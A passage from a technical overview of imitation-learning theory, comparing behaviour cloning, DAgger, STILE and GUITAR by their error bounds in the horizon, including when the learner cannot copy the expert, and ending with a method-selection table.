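They also prove that no method, even one that can query the expert, improves on H/N for every class of policies. This holds even with a deterministic expert, known dynamics and only two candidate policies. In one such task, each run has a 1/N probability of starting in a state that it never leaves, and the two candidates differ only in that state. About 37 per cent of the time, none of the recordings includes the state, and a learner that then guesses wrong loses up to H. Practice runs don't help, because they rarely start there either. Recoverability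 doesn't help, because the total loss can reach H even though each mistake adds only 1.

Interaction can still help when the expert's first action is very hard to predict but its later corrections are simple. A clone has to learn the first action, while DAgger can get it wrong and learn to recover. Interaction can also help when the expert never visits a state that would reveal which candidate policy it follows. Ordinary cloning and DAgger both miss that state, but a learner that deliberately explores can find it.

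Foster and colleagues ran experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, varying the horizon from 50 to 500 and scaling the rewards to keep the expert's average return fixed. The clone's loss didn't grow with the horizon, and in the game it fell slightly. The loss did grow on a language task where a model had to close open brackets in the right order. Longer versions of that task need a more complex policy, so the condition on C fails. In every test, the learner had the same network design as the expert, which guaranteed the first condition. The experiments therefore support the theorem when its conditions hold, but they don't cover a learner that can't copy the expert.

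### When the learner cannot copy the expert

Robots often cannot reproduce an expert's behaviour. A driving system may not recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to at a junction, and a humanoid robot's joints don't move like a person's. The expert's policy is then outside the set of policies the learner can follow, and some error remains no matter how many demonstrations it gets.

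Foster and colleagues acknowledge that cloning's dependence on the horizon can return when even the best policy in the class mispredicts a fraction ε of the expert's actions. Cloning that minimizes the number of mismatched actions then has a bound of order RH(ln(C/δ)/N + ε), which is tight in general. With R = H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the ε term contributes 10, out of a possible 100, and no amount of data reduces it. Cloning with the log loss keeps a bound without the extra factor of H only if some policy in the class has a distribution over whole runs close to the expert's, which is a much stronger requirement than a small error per step.

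Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, asked what a learner can do with a model or simulator. Their first algorithm, STILE, compares the candidate policies in pairs and selects one whose state-action visits are close to those in the recordings. In the discounted setting, its gap is at most

(3/(1 − γ)) · (smallest distance from any candidate's visit distribution to the expert's) + a term of order √(ln C/N)/(1 − γ).

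The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) appears only once in each term, so the error from misspecification no longer grows with the square of the horizon. STILE, a matching method, succeeds by judging each policy on the states that policy visits. But it compares every pair of candidate policies, and a million candidates make about 500 billion pairs, so it is impractical for neural networks.

An obstacle of this kind is unavoidable without further assumptions. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a 2024 lower bound for tasks with two actions and about 2^H states. For any C up to 2^H, there is a class of C policies, not including the expert's, for which every successful algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to C, which can mean a million queries when H = 20. The queries can go to a simulator or to an expert who reports the value of each action.

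Their practical algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between updating the reward and improving the policy from restarts in recorded states. Its guarantee depends on a quantity called the policy completeness error, ε_Π. To find it, take any policy in the learner's class and any permitted reward. Compute how much the best possible change of action would gain, averaged over the expert's states, and subtract the most that any policy in the class could gain. The largest such difference is ε_Π. With an exact estimate of the expert's behaviour, the gap is at most

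Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(ln|R|/n),

where ε is the planner's error, |R| is the number of candidate rewards and n is the number of rounds. More computation reduces the last two terms but not the first.

This measure ignores differences that don't affect any permitted reward. Suppose the guard robot is too wide for the expert's usual corridor and must take another of equal length. A clone mispredicts the expert's turn every time. But if the features record only how well the robot watches each room, taking the other corridor doesn't change them, so it adds nothing to ε_Π.

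Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe the guarantee as linear in H when ε_Π is bounded by a constant. But no policy can lose more than H when rewards are at most 1, so the bound is informative only if ε_Π is well below 1 and the planner's error is well below 1/H. If the learner cannot recover from mistakes, ε_Π can itself be as large as H.

Restarting in the expert's states can also waste effort if the learner can't reach those states itself. For example, a robot may learn to finish a backflip from halfway but still be unable to get halfway. The ideal restart states are those that the best policy within the learner's abilities would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, but recordings of the same robot doing the task imperfectly may cover many of those states. In theory, adding such recordings should help when there are enough of them and they include the states that policy would visit.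 In simulated control tasks where the learner couldn't reach the expert's states or the dynamics had been altered, restarting from this kind of data worked better than restarting only from the expert's states.

### Choosing a method

The table gives the method that each set of assumptions favours, with rewards of up to 1 per step and without constants:

| Assumptions | Method | Bound on the gap |
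|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert inside a class of C policies shared across steps | Log-loss cloning | H ln C/N |
| Deterministic expert with a separate rule for each step, no model | Cloning | SH²/N |
| The same expert, with a model or simulator | Replay estimation | min(SH^{3/2}/N, H√(S/N)) |
| Reward linear in k known features, with a model | Feature matching | H√(ln k/N) |
| Expert outside the class, simulator with restarts | GUITAR | Hε_Π, plus planning and reward-learning errors |

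If a task meets the assumptions of both the first and fourth rows, the choice depends on whether the policy or the reward is simpler to describe. On Abbeel and Ng's 2004 grid with 64 features, a stationary policy picks one of four actions in each of 16,384 states, so ln C is about 22,700. Cloning's bound stays above the largest possible loss until there are more than 22,700 demonstrations. The bound for feature matching falls to 20 per cent of that loss after 100 demonstrations and 6 per cent after 1,000. Cloning's bound doesn't become the lower of the two until about 124 million demonstrations.

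If the features are the same 64 but the expert follows one of 22,000 simple rules, ln C is only 10, and cloning's bound drops below the one for feature matching after about 24 demonstrations. If that expert randomises, cloning loses its faster rate, and its bound may never drop below the one for matching. A designer without a model or simulator can't use feature matching in either case, and has to choose a policy class that is small enough for cloning but still contains the expert's policy.
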